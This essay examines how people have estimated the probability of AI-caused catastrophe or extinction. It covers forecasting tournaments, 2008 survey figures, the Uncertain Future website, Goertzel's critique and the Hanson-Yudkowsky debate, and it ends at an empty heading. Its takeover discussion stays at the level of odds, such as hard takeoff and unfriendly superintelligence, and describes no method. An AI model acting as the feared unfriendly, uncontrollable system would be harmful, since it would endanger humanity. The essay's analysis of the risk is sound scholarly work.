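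Nobody can settle the probability of an AI catastrophe by taking more measurements, as they might for an object's orbit. Forecasters have tried basing estimates on the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that we can't learn from any of these whether people can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

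Two forecasters can apply the same rule correctly and get very different probabilities because they chose different past cases. Under an old rule of thumb from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, if something has happened s times in n cases, the chance of its happening next time is (s + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose, with invented counts, that one forecaster lists 100 major inventions, none of which wiped out humanity. The rule gives 1/102, or about 1%. Another forecaster lists ten cases in which a more capable species moved into the territory of a less capable one, which died out in six of them. The rule gives 7/12, or about 58%.

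Real disagreements about AI look rather like this. Lohn describes a study in which people who were very concerned about AI were swayed by the precedent of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones to extinction, while the sceptics thought sweeping changes tend to be slow. One can combine several reference classes, as Freitas-Groff (2023) tried to do for AI, but someone must still decide what to include and how to interpret it.

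More data of the wrong sort would not help much. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal considers extending the trend in deaths that AI has already caused. This would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but the estimate would apply to present AI, not to the future technology that people are worried about.

### Stating a range

A forecaster who cannot choose between classes or models can report a range, such as 1% to 30%. Whether that is precise enough depends on the decision. If a precaution is worth taking at any risk above 0.5%, everyone who accepts the range should support it. If another is worth taking only above 10%, the range does not settle whether to take it, and people must decide how much weight to give each end, which amounts to choosing a single probability.

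Ranges are also awkward to combine. Lohn imagines two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. If both simply don't know about the rest, neither has offered any evidence against catastrophe. Their combined support for it is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%, and the upper limit is 100%. But if both are confident that there will be no catastrophe in the remaining 85% and 80%, a standard rule gives

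(0.15 × 0.20) / (0.15 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.80) ≈ 0.042,

or about 4%. The same pair of figures can thus lead to a range of 32% to 100% or to a single estimate of 4%. An expert who says "20%" needs to explain what the other 80% stands for.

### Should governments ignore the numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that existing estimates of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can convince a sceptic, they say, by pointing to similar past events, by deriving the figure from a trustworthy theory, or by having a good record on comparable questions. For AI they find no suitable reference class, no adequate theory and no way to check a forecaster's record. They therefore regard each estimate as a guess, a feeling dressed up as a number. Yudkowsky had described such guesses in much the same way in 2008.

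They do not object in principle to giving unique events a probability. They are concerned with what a democratic government owes its citizens. If it restricts the release of open AI models, for example, it harms people and companies who could have used them, and it should be able to justify this to them with more than somebody's guess of a 10% probability.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. A common scoring rule also encourages higher estimates, because a forecaster who gives an event zero probability receives an infinite penalty if it happens. They acknowledge reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but set these aside because they think the burden of proof falls on those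 who want to restrict AI.

In the comments at AI Snake Oil, the blog that carried the essay, Aryeh Englander replied that uncertainty is a problem for both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restricting AI development would be "likely to increase x-risk", meaning existential risk. That is also a probability judgement about an unprecedented situation, and if the evidence is too thin to support "10%", it is too thin to support "likely". Englander agreed that governments should prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thought those policies should also help if the risk is high. I find no good answer to this in the essay, where Narayanan and Kapoor scrutinized only one side.

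In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, defends giving such events probabilities, both in general and as an aid to policy. This is compatible with much of what Narayanan and Kapoor want. They ask forecasters to publish their evidence and methods so that officials can judge whether the justification is good enough, and a forecaster can do that and still give a number.

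Another reader of the essay questioned what the number means. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an impact if nobody tries to deflect the asteroid, then estimate how much a deflection mission would reduce it. AI has no such baseline, because without human activity there would be no AI. Companies also try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product, so it is hard to say what "doing nothing about safety" would look like. A probability of AI catastrophe is therefore ambiguous unless the forecaster states what people are assumed to do in the meantime.

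### The tournament of 2022

The largest careful attempt to collect such numbers was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the participants were 89 specialists in the various dangers and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. They made forecasts, explained them and spent months trying to persuade one another. Because nobody could check forecasts about 2100 in time to award prizes, the Institute tested bonuses for persuasive explanations and for correctly predicting what other participants would forecast.

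| Event by 2100 | Median specialist | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% (AI specialists) | 0.38% |

The typical specialist's estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was about eight times the typical superforecaster's. The specialists also disagreed among themselves, with a quarter putting the risk at 0.25% or less and another quarter at 12% or more.

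Months of argument changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence impartially. It is less puzzling if they were looking for confirmation of their existing views and had little fear of being proved wrong soon. The format may also have contributed. One participant recalled waiting over a week for replies to written comments, by which time the details were hard to remember. Also, 51% of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

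About 42% of the specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The specialists were not a random sample of their fields, and this difference supports Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion of a selection effect, but it cannot show which group was closer to the truth.

In a separate survey of the public, people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the questions used odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. A member of the Institute's staff expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, because most of the specialists had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Even a much smaller effect could be larger than the eightfold gap between the specialists and the superforecasters.

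The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to look for questions, answerable by 2030, whose answers would most change their minds. It reported that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

### What the short-range questions can test

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both specialists and superforecasters had underestimated AI. On four tests of AI ability, specialists had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and superforecasters 9.7%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome that specialists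 had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%.

If we multiply the probabilities of the four results as though they were independent, the specialists' forecasts come out about 65 times better supported than the superforecasters'. The real advantage is much smaller, because fast progress in AI generally would raise all four scores together. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat simple predictions that nothing would change or that current trends would continue.

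Accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with views about long-term risk. But even if the best short-range forecasters had all agreed about extinction, their record would not have validated their estimate. The chance that AI causes extinction is the chance that sufficiently powerful AI arrives, multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone. Mathematics tests provide evidence about the arrival of powerful AI. A superforecaster who raises the chance of arrival from 40% to 80% should also raise an extinction estimate of 0.38% to 0.76%. The chance that such an AI then kills everyone stays the same, because no question in the tournament has tested it.

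Scores are also poor at revealing errors about very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1% and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. They calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scored higher.

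Those totals are large partly because they assume the two forecasters answer different questions, so chance can outweigh the difference between them. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 questions would be enough. If all the questions concerned events with a true chance below 1%, roughly 1,000 would be enough. A tournament designed for rare events could therefore detect this fault, but 38 answers are too few.

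Waiting until 2100 would not settle the matter either. The median AI specialist gave humanity a 97% chance of surviving until then and the median superforecaster gave it 99.62%, so survival would barely favour one forecast over the other. If humanity does not survive, nobody will be there to compare them. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had recognised in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the usual methods were a bad fit for this subject because feedback is slow and good short-term substitutes are lacking.

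### The 2026 update

A newer survey removes part of the ambiguity by asking for conditional probabilities. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). The median expert's answer depended heavily on how fast AI was assumed to improve up to 2030.

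| Catastrophe caused by AI | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow case AI is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid case it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work. These figures are not a revision of the 3% from 2022, because the panel was different and the death of a tenth of humanity is far short of extinction. But readers can combine them with their own view of AI progress. Someone who thought the two cases were equally likely and ruled out anything in between would put the risk by 2100 at 6%.

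Progress is also the part forecasters can check, and it continues to surprise them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that opened on 20 April 2026. It asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert takes. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

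Surprises like this are a good reason to give the rapid case more weight, and so to move from the 2% towards the 10%, but they are not evidence that 10% is the right figure for that case. A forecaster could predict every new record in software and still have no idea how often machines that surpass people at everything would kill a tenth of humanity.

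## Who did state numbers at the time, and on what basis?

Several people with much the same evidence as Yudkowsky stated numbers in these years. Bostrom, who co-edited the book containing Yudkowsky's AI chapter, estimated existential risk as a whole, and participants in a 2008 conference at which Yudkowsky spoke estimated the risk from AI in particular. The Institute built a website that turned visitors' guesses about AI into probabilities. Nearly all of these numbers were personal judgements or combinations of them.

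### Bostrom's 25%

In 2002 Bostrom gave a lower limit for the chance of an existential disaster from any cause. He wrote that in his subjective opinion "setting this probability lower than 25% would be misguided", and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He gave no deadline, and Aird's (2020) database of such estimates has a question mark for the number of years. Bostrom may have had a couple of centuries or less in mind, since his next paragraph is about dangers over that period.

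The figure covers more than extinction, because Bostrom also counted a permanent halt to technological progress as an existential disaster. He gave no separate figure for AI, but he ranked badly programmed superintelligence among the more likely causes of sudden extinction.

Bostrom did not calculate the 25%. He suggested guessing at underlying factors, such as how much harder it is to defend against self-replicating machines than to build them, and then checking the result against some very general arguments. One of these is that we see no sign of alien civilisations, so some step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation that spreads through space must be extremely unlikely. If that step is still ahead of us, our prospects are poor. But Bostrom thought it could easily be in our past, such as the origin of life, so we can infer little about the future from the argument. He added that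 existential risk would deserve very serious attention even if the probability were only about 1%, so his case for studying it did not depend on the 25%.

Other writers gave figures that look similar but measure different things. According to Aird, the philosopher John Leslie wrote in 1996 that humanity's chance of surviving the next five centuries was "perhaps as high as 70 percent". In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees put the odds that our present civilisation would survive to the end of the century at "no better than fifty-fifty". If the yearly risk is constant, Leslie's 30% chance of extinction over five centuries comes to about 7% per century. Rees's 50% for this century is about seven times as high, but it also covers a collapse of civilisation that some people survive.

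### The Oxford survey

The best-known figures for AI from this period come from the Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks, held from 17 to 20 July 2008. The organisers passed round an informal survey asking participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported these medians:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
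|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Worst natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

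In the participants' median estimates, AI tied with nanotechnology weapons as the most likely cause of extinction, and it was the only danger with the same median for a billion deaths as for extinction. For natural pandemics, the median for a billion deaths was a hundred times the median for extinction. Participants seem to have thought, much as Yudkowsky did, that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone, though the two medians may have come from different people.

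Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the true medians could be lower. They also warned of availability bias, which leads people to overrate dangers that come to mind easily, and of unpacking bias, which leads people to give a higher total when someone lists the possibilities separately. They plotted each answer as a grey dot but did not state how many people answered.

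Most of those attending were experts on other dangers, such as asteroids, nuclear weapons and disease, and few worked on AI, so the 5% is largely the opinion of well-informed outsiders. Yudkowsky gave a talk on the second day, but the report names no respondents, so it does not show whether he filled in the form.

The question was also narrower than the Institute's concern. As a comment in *Existential risk from AI survey results* points out, participants estimated only the chance of extinction by 2100 from superintelligent AI. Their estimates did not cover later disasters or a future in which people survive under the permanent control of a badly designed machine.

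The survey also had no question about how likely superintelligent AI was to exist by 2100, so its results don't show how dangerous participants thought it would be if it were built. Two participants could both have given a 5% chance that it would cause extinction and still have disagreed about this. If one thought it had a 50% chance of existing by then, that answer implied a 10% chance of extinction if it were built. If the other thought it had only a 6% chance of existing, the same answer implied a chance of about 83%, in agreement with Yudkowsky about the conditional danger.

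### The forecast Yudkowsky withdrew

At the end of the biases chapter, Yudkowsky recalls that he once put a 90% chance on AI being developed between 2005 and 2025, "with the peak in 2018". He calls this "complete gibberish" and asks why he thought he could produce such a tight probability distribution for a problem like that.

He gave no date or reference for the forecast, and the original statement remains untraced. He made at least one similar guess. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous website that collects failed predictions, quotes him as saying in 2001 that he expected a self-improving AI to take off between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The quotation is second-hand, but the range matches one that Yudkowsky explained elsewhere. He had started with his real guess for the Singularity, about 2008 to 2015, and widened the range until the Singularity no longer seemed very likely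 to fall outside it.

The Substance P expert made the same mistake. If Yudkowsky produced the 90% range this way, he was right to distrust it. The usual remedy is a wider range, but he did not offer one in the chapter.

The window closed at the end of 2025. By then AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and millions of people were using programs that could write essays and computer code. Nobody had built a machine that could do nearly all intellectual work or one that had set off an intelligence explosion. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten from around that time, gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034.

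The forecast therefore failed if "Artificial Intelligence" meant a machine of broadly human ability, as Yudkowsky almost certainly intended. One failure is weak evidence of bad judgement, and he had already withdrawn the forecast in 2006, soon after the period it covered had begun, for a better reason than its eventual failure.

Other people's forecasts were very different. AI Impacts, a research project that collects AI forecasting surveys, describes one from 2005 in which 26 technology experts gave a median date of 2085 for an AI that could do everything a human brain does. In a poll at a 2006 AI conference, 41% of respondents thought it would take more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence.

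Institute researchers later helped test forecasts of this kind by searching the literature for old predictions. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* analyses 95 that they found. Experts disagreed widely, and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had already failed. Many forecasters put AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were writing. Yudkowsky's peak in 2018 fits this pattern if he chose it in 2003 or earlier.

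### The Uncertain Future

In the summer of 2008, while Yudkowsky was arguing against invented numbers, some of his colleagues were building a website that asked people to supply their own. The Singularity Institute's *Uncertain Future*, a short description of the software, lists seven developers, including Anna Salamon and Rolf Nelson. Nelson had asked in the spring of 2008 why people are so reluctant to give probabilities. The Institute announced the site's release on 12 December 2009.

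Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues explained the purpose of their site in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, presented at a philosophy conference in July 2009. They complained that the best-known futurists each describe a single future, and that people place too much confidence in stories they can easily picture. Their site made users enter a range of possibilities for each question and say how likely each part of the range was. Many users then found that they had given the future they considered most likely a probability of less than half.

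The front page of The Uncertain Future, *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, gives the overall question as "When will human-level AI be invented?", which users answered in parts.

| What the user estimated | What the answer affected |
|---|---|
| Whether human-level AI is possible in principle | The chance of ever copying the brain in software |
| When computer chips will stop improving at their usual pace, how much computing power a brain-like AI needs, and how much money the richest project will have | The chance of having enough hardware by each year |
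| When neuroscientists will know enough about the brain | The chance of having enough knowledge by each year |
| The chance of AI designed without copying the brain | A second route to AI |
| The chance that nuclear war or another disaster stops research | How far disasters might delay AI |
| Whether embryo selection or other methods will produce cleverer researchers | How far AI might come sooner |

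For brain-like AI, *A5 Math*, one of the site's technical pages, multiplies three chances. Suppose a user is 90% sure that AI is possible, 80% sure that the hardware will be good enough by 2040 and 50% sure that the neuroscience will be. The chance of brain-like AI by 2040 is then

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36.

If the user also gives AI of any other design a 30% chance by 2040, the chance of at least one kind is

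1 − (1 − 0.36) × (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.55.

The last step is the important one for the missing number. *A10 Math* combines the chance of AI with the chance of a disaster to find the chance that "business-as-usual" has ended. With a 20% chance of disaster, and leaving out the adjustments for delays and cleverer researchers, this is

0.55 + 0.20 − 0.55 × 0.20 = 0.64.

The 64% is the chance that by 2040 either somebody has built human-level AI or a disaster has stopped research. It does not depend on whether the AI turns out to be beneficial or harmful. The Uncertain Future gave a probability of AI arriving and a probability of AI or disaster, but no probability of a catastrophe caused by AI.

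The developers did not think catastrophes were too uncertain to estimate, since they asked users for the chance of disasters that had never happened, such as an engineered plague or self-replicating machines. But their model stopped when AI arrived. The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that human-level AI would transform the world "for better or worse", and that the outcome "could be catastrophic" without carefully programmed human-friendly goals. It refers readers to Yudkowsky's AI chapter, which has no number either.

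The same page contains the most direct defense of invented probabilities that the Institute published in this period. People crossing a road look out for cars but not for falling anvils. They have no statistics on anvils, but they still think cars are more likely. By this argument, people who refuse to state probabilities still have them, because they act on them.

The page also addresses the worry that a user might assign a 5% probability to something that better-informed people would put at one in a million. This is not a serious mistake, because someone who says 5% already expects that learning more would bring the estimate close to zero 19 times out of 20. Saying one in a million when the evidence supports 5% is far worse. The developers accepted that users would be overconfident and told them to widen their ranges.

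The main fault in their model, which they admitted, is that it treats a user's uncertainties as independent. If copying a brain turns out to require modelling every neuron, it will need both more hardware and more neuroscience. Suppose each has a 50% chance of being ready by some year. The chance that both are ready is 25% if they are independent, but 50% if they always arrive together. The model's last step also seems to count disasters against AI twice. According to The Uncertain Future's *How your answers were used to produce the timeline above*, the site had already lowered the chance of AI to allow for disasters that stop research, but the final formula treats AI and disaster as unrelated.

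The site showed experts' opinions beside some of the questions. It gave Rees's odds of human extinction this century as 50%, but in 2003 he had given that figure as the odds that civilisation would survive.

Probably few people used *The Uncertain Future* for long. In a *LessWrong* discussion of the site, one user gave up after the answer boxes kept returning to their old values. Another pointed out in 2013 that web browsers had largely abandoned Java, which the site ran on.

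### Nielsen's ranges

The physicist Michael Nielsen used a much simpler method in a blog post from around 2010. Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, divided the prospect into three steps and asked what range of probabilities a reasonable person could give each one. Write H for human-level AI within a hundred years, R for its rapid improvement far beyond human intelligence, and S for the resulting transformation of the world. Since each step requires the one before,

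P(S) = P(H) × P(R | H) × P(S | R).

| Step | Widest reasonable range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI within a century | 10% to 90% | 20% to 80% |
| Rapid self-improvement, if so | 10% to 90% | 20% to 80% |
| Transformation of the world, if so | 20% to 90% | 30% to 80% |
| All three | 0.2% to 73% | 1.2% to 51% |

The highest figure is about 365 times the lowest in the wide range and over 40 times the lowest in the moderate range. Both ranges are far too wide for most decisions, but they rule out some common opinions. Nielsen had met intelligent people who were utterly certain that the Singularity was nonsense, yet even the most sceptical person he considered reasonable must give it one chance in 500. He argued that anyone who gives human-level AI a 1% chance is claiming to understand how thought works and why computers can't do it, which nobody understood.

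A reader objected that this reasoning would also give a respectable probability to a teacup in orbit, since we know little about that either. Nielsen replied that a very low figure was justified for a teapot orbiting Saturn. People have sent few spacecraft there, and engineers control the weight of spacecraft so tightly that somebody would have noticed a teapot. Assigning a very low probability requires knowledge of this kind, which he thought the sceptics about AI lacked.

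Another reader raised a more serious objection, that the result depends on how many steps one chooses. If we divide the last step in two and give each half a range of 20% to 90%, the total range becomes 0.04% to 66%, although nothing about the world has changed. Nielsen answered that dividing a step leaves its true probability the same. That is correct, but he had based his ranges on a general feeling about what is reasonable for a single step, so the objection still applies.

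Like the Institute's website, Nielsen gave no probability of catastrophe. His Singularity would make the world unrecognisable, which could be wonderful or fatal. To forecast disaster, he would have needed a fourth factor, the chance that the transformation goes badly. The Institute claimed to know more about this than anyone else.

### Did anyone at the Institute supply that factor?

None of the Institute's main texts from 2001 to 2010 gives a numerical estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, and neither does The Uncertain Future. Aird's list of estimates for AI includes none from the Institute's staff in those years. Its earliest entry is the 5% from the Oxford survey, and the next is from 2014. The list contains only what Aird and other contributors found, and Yudkowsky wrote a great deal on mailing lists, so he may have mentioned a figure that they missed.

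The closest candidate is a 5% estimate for Eurisko that later readers attribute to Yudkowsky, who in 2001 had called the self-modifying program's risk "real (albeit tiny)." As they describe it, this was the chance that Eurisko would bring about the Singularity, given what anyone knew when Lenat first ran it. The estimate was made long after the program had failed to do so, and it doesn't address what would have happened to people if it had succeeded.

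## What is lost when a risk is stated only in words?

A warning given only in words leaves readers to decide how strong it is. By 2010 some of the Institute's closest readers were complaining about this, including a former Director of Research.

### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel led OpenCog, an open-source AI project that the Institute helped fund in 2008. In October 2010 he explained his disagreement with the Institute in an essay that also appeared on the site of IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies. He rejected what he called the "Scary Idea", the claim that anyone who moves towards advanced AI without a "provably non-dangerous" design is highly likely to bring the human race to an involuntary end.

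Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and found no clear argument for this claim, so he built one himself from four premises.

| Premise | Goertzel's view |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably be unfriendly | "Reasonably plausible", though he was not convinced |
| Human values are fragile, so an AI with roughly human values may soon lose all respect for them | Doubtful, because values have kept changing through history and seem fairly robust |
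| A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AI reaches a certain level, and people could do little to stop it | Possible, but he did not know how to estimate the odds, and he expected AI to approach that level gradually |
| A hard takeoff is highly likely to end badly unless the AI was provably Friendly from the start | He had no strong sense of the probability |

He summed up the argument in two steps. An advanced AI without a provably Friendly design will probably have a hard takeoff, and the takeoff will then probably produce a machine that does not keep humans around. Two probable steps do not always make a probable conclusion. If "probably" means 55% both times, the chance of disaster is 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%. If it means 95%, the chance is about 90%. If the two probabilities are equal, each must be above about 71% for the conclusion to be more likely than not.

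Goertzel also had to guess how confident the Institute was, and his guess changed as he wrote. He put the claim as "highly likely" in his definition and "almost sure" further on, and elsewhere he said the Institute was telling AI researchers that success was "bound to kill everybody". One of the Institute's defenders later told him he had misunderstood. The defender took the same body of writing to mean that disaster was merely possible and that good engineers design for the worst case.

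Goertzel objected that showing something scary is possible is very different from showing that it is likely. That is a fair criticism of much of the AI chapter, but he could not show that disaster was unlikely either. He wanted to build early systems such as "artificial toddlers", study their behaviour, and use the results to decide what to do next. Whether that is prudent depends partly on the chance of a sudden takeoff during that work, which he admitted he could not estimate.

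He added that Hanson, Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil did not accept the Scary Idea. In a comment a few days later, Carl Shulman recalled that Bostrom put the chance of AI by 2100 near 50% and the chance of existential catastrophe, if AI was developed by then, near 20%. Together these give about a 10% chance of such a catastrophe. If Shulman remembered correctly, Bostrom rejected "highly likely" but still thought AI one of the worst dangers of the century. Without these numbers, readers might have thought that Bostrom was not very worried.

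### Kruel asks for the calculation

Alexander Kruel, a German reader of *LessWrong* who posted as XiXiDu, had made a similar complaint that August. In *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, which he later revised, he compared the Institute's case to a "castle in the air", with estimates that support one another but do not rest on data. He could follow many of the arguments but could not tell how much to believe them. He also asked why other people who knew the subject were not acting equally alarmed.

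Yudkowsky replied that Kruel should discount the benefit of each cause by the probability that its claims were true, then give to the cause with the highest result. He wrote that doubt was no excuse for doing nothing, because "Your difficulties in judgment should be factored into a probability estimate." But he did not offer a probability of his own, and Kruel asked in return, "Where are the formulas? What are the variables?"

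Kruel tried again in November 2010 with *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, which asked the Institute to state its subjective probabilities and show how it had reached them. He wanted the calculation to cover gradual as well as sudden development, the chance that an AI would be harmless, and the cost of slowing research down. He explained in the comments that he wanted a formula into which people could put their own estimates, and did not expect figures that would survive academic review. The Institute's website The Uncertain Future already offered such a formula for the arrival of AI, but not for what would happen afterwards.

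People in the Institute's circle disagreed. Michael Vassar, who then led the Institute, thought such a paper would not be useful but invited Kruel to attempt it. Shulman said he would try to write up the rough calculations that motivated him if he found time. Another reader quoted Michael Anissimov, who had worked on The Uncertain Future. Anissimov called the preference for vague phrases "hedging yourself into meaninglessness" and urged futurists to give probabilities that people could record and check.

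In the same discussion, a commenter called jimrandomh suggested that the Institute gave no numbers because it could offer only order-of-magnitude guesses, which would give people who had already made up their minds something to attack. That may well be right, but without numbers even Kruel, who donated to the Institute, could not tell how likely it thought disaster was.

### Ten per cent or seventy?

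Yudkowsky had also told Kruel to read his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, where a diligent reader would have found some figures. On 18 November 2008, Hanson listed among their points of agreement that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century. They disagreed most about whether a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and wrote that Yudkowsky "seems to put it as over 10%" (reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, 2013).

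Some readers of the original post found this disappointing. One thought that a gap of nine percentage points was too small to justify such a dramatic build-up, unless Yudkowsky's real figure was closer to 70%. Yudkowsky replied, "Next century? Sure, >70%." Hanson then agreed that their disagreement was substantial.

Hanson's guess of over 10% was technically correct, since Yudkowsky's own figure was 70%. But even after hosting Yudkowsky's essays on his blog for two years, Hanson chose a figure much too low to convey what Yudkowsky believed. Yudkowsky corrected that impression with a single number. The chapter in the 2013 book includes Hanson's guess but leaves out Yudkowsky's reply.

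Hanson and Yudkowsky were also estimating different probabilities. When asked, Hanson said he meant the chance of a takeoff given that somebody builds a hand-coded AI. Yudkowsky was estimating the chance of a takeoff in the next hundred years. If they were discussing the same event, Yudkowsky's conditional figure must have been at least as high as his figure for the century, so they disagreed even more than it seemed.

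Both figures give the probability of an event that Hanson said would make Friendliness necessary, not the probability of catastrophe. Yudkowsky did not say how likely he thought it was that the builders would have a Friendly design ready. Assuming he thought an unfriendly takeoff practically certain to be fatal, his 70% would imply a 35% risk of catastrophe within the century if he gave the builders an even chance, and a 63% risk if he gave them one chance in ten.

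Elsewhere in the debate, Yudkowsky and Hanson compared how surprised they would be if their predictions failed. Yudkowsky wrote that he would be "downright indignant" if minds running a million times faster than human brains did not speed up technology. He asked how Hanson would feel if the long-run pattern of economic growth that Hanson relied on did not continue. Hanson gave that a probability of between a quarter and a half, which he called one or two "bits" of surprise, like a coin landing heads once or twice in a row. Readers could tell from this how tentative Hanson was about his theory, but they could not convert Yudkowsky's indignation into odds.

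### How people read "probable"

Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, found that professionals disagreed about what words for probability meant. According to Asterisk's *How Not To Predict The Future*, he asked 23 NATO analysts in the 1960s to convert phrases from intelligence reports into percentages. One might take "probable" to mean a 30% chance and another 80%. Kent wanted analysts to use a few expressions with fixed odds, but his advice was largely ignored for decades.

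People who write a sentence together can still mean different probabilities by it. Kent recalled in a 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*, that in 1951 he and his colleagues had agreed to call an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but when he asked the others what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The Institute's 2010 brief had seven authors, who agreed to write that human survival "would become unlikely". The wording doesn't show whether they had similar figures in mind.

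The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, tried to solve this by defining its terms. In its reports, "likely" means a chance of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "unlikely" no more than 33%. In a 2014 study covering 24 countries and 17 languages, David Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from the reports and asked what probabilities the words meant. People's answers were closer to 50% than the official definitions, so they took "very likely" to mean a lower probability, and "very unlikely" a higher one, than the panel intended. Their answers came closer to the definitions when the researchers printed the numerical range beside each word.

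If readers treat warnings about AI in the same way, they will have heard Yudkowsky's strongest phrases as milder than he meant them, much as Hanson did. His favourite word, "probably", also covers a wide range of chances. A 55% chance is "probable" in ordinary English but too low for the climate panel's "likely", while 95% is high enough for its "very likely". His statement that an unfriendly superhuman AI "probably counts as a total loss for humanity" could mean 55% or 95%.

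### Rough categories and misunderstood words

Stating a risk only in words loses information because each word covers a range of probabilities, and readers may disagree about what that range is. The disagreement usually causes much more of the loss.

Suppose the true chance of an event is p and someone reports q. The average squared error, on which lower scores are better, is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

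The first part is unavoidable, and the second is the penalty for reporting the wrong number. A perfectly calibrated forecaster whose probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 would have an average score of about 0.167. If the forecaster could use only a few equal-sized verbal grades, and everybody read each grade as its midpoint, the score would worsen as follows.

| Verbal grades | Average penalty | Increase in error |
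|---|---|---|
| 2 ("probable" and "improbable") | 0.0208 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 0.0093 | 5.6% |
| 7 | 0.0017 | 1.0% |

This forecaster therefore loses very little by using seven words with agreed meanings. But if the forecaster uses a word to mean 95% and a reader takes it to mean 55%, the penalty is 0.4², or 0.16, about 94 times the loss from using the seven agreed words.

In a 2018 study, *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 forecasts of world events and rounded them to match common verbal expressions, including those recommended to American intelligence analysts. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. This is evidence that people can make finer distinctions than "likely" and "very likely", at least about events whose outcomes they will soon learn, but it does not show that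 anyone can do so about superhuman AI.

The squared error also understates a loss that matters for existential risk. "Remote" would describe both a one-in-a-thousand chance and a one-in-a-million chance, and confusing them barely changes the score. But with seven billion people alive, the first means seven million expected deaths and the second means seven thousand.

### A donor reads "probably"

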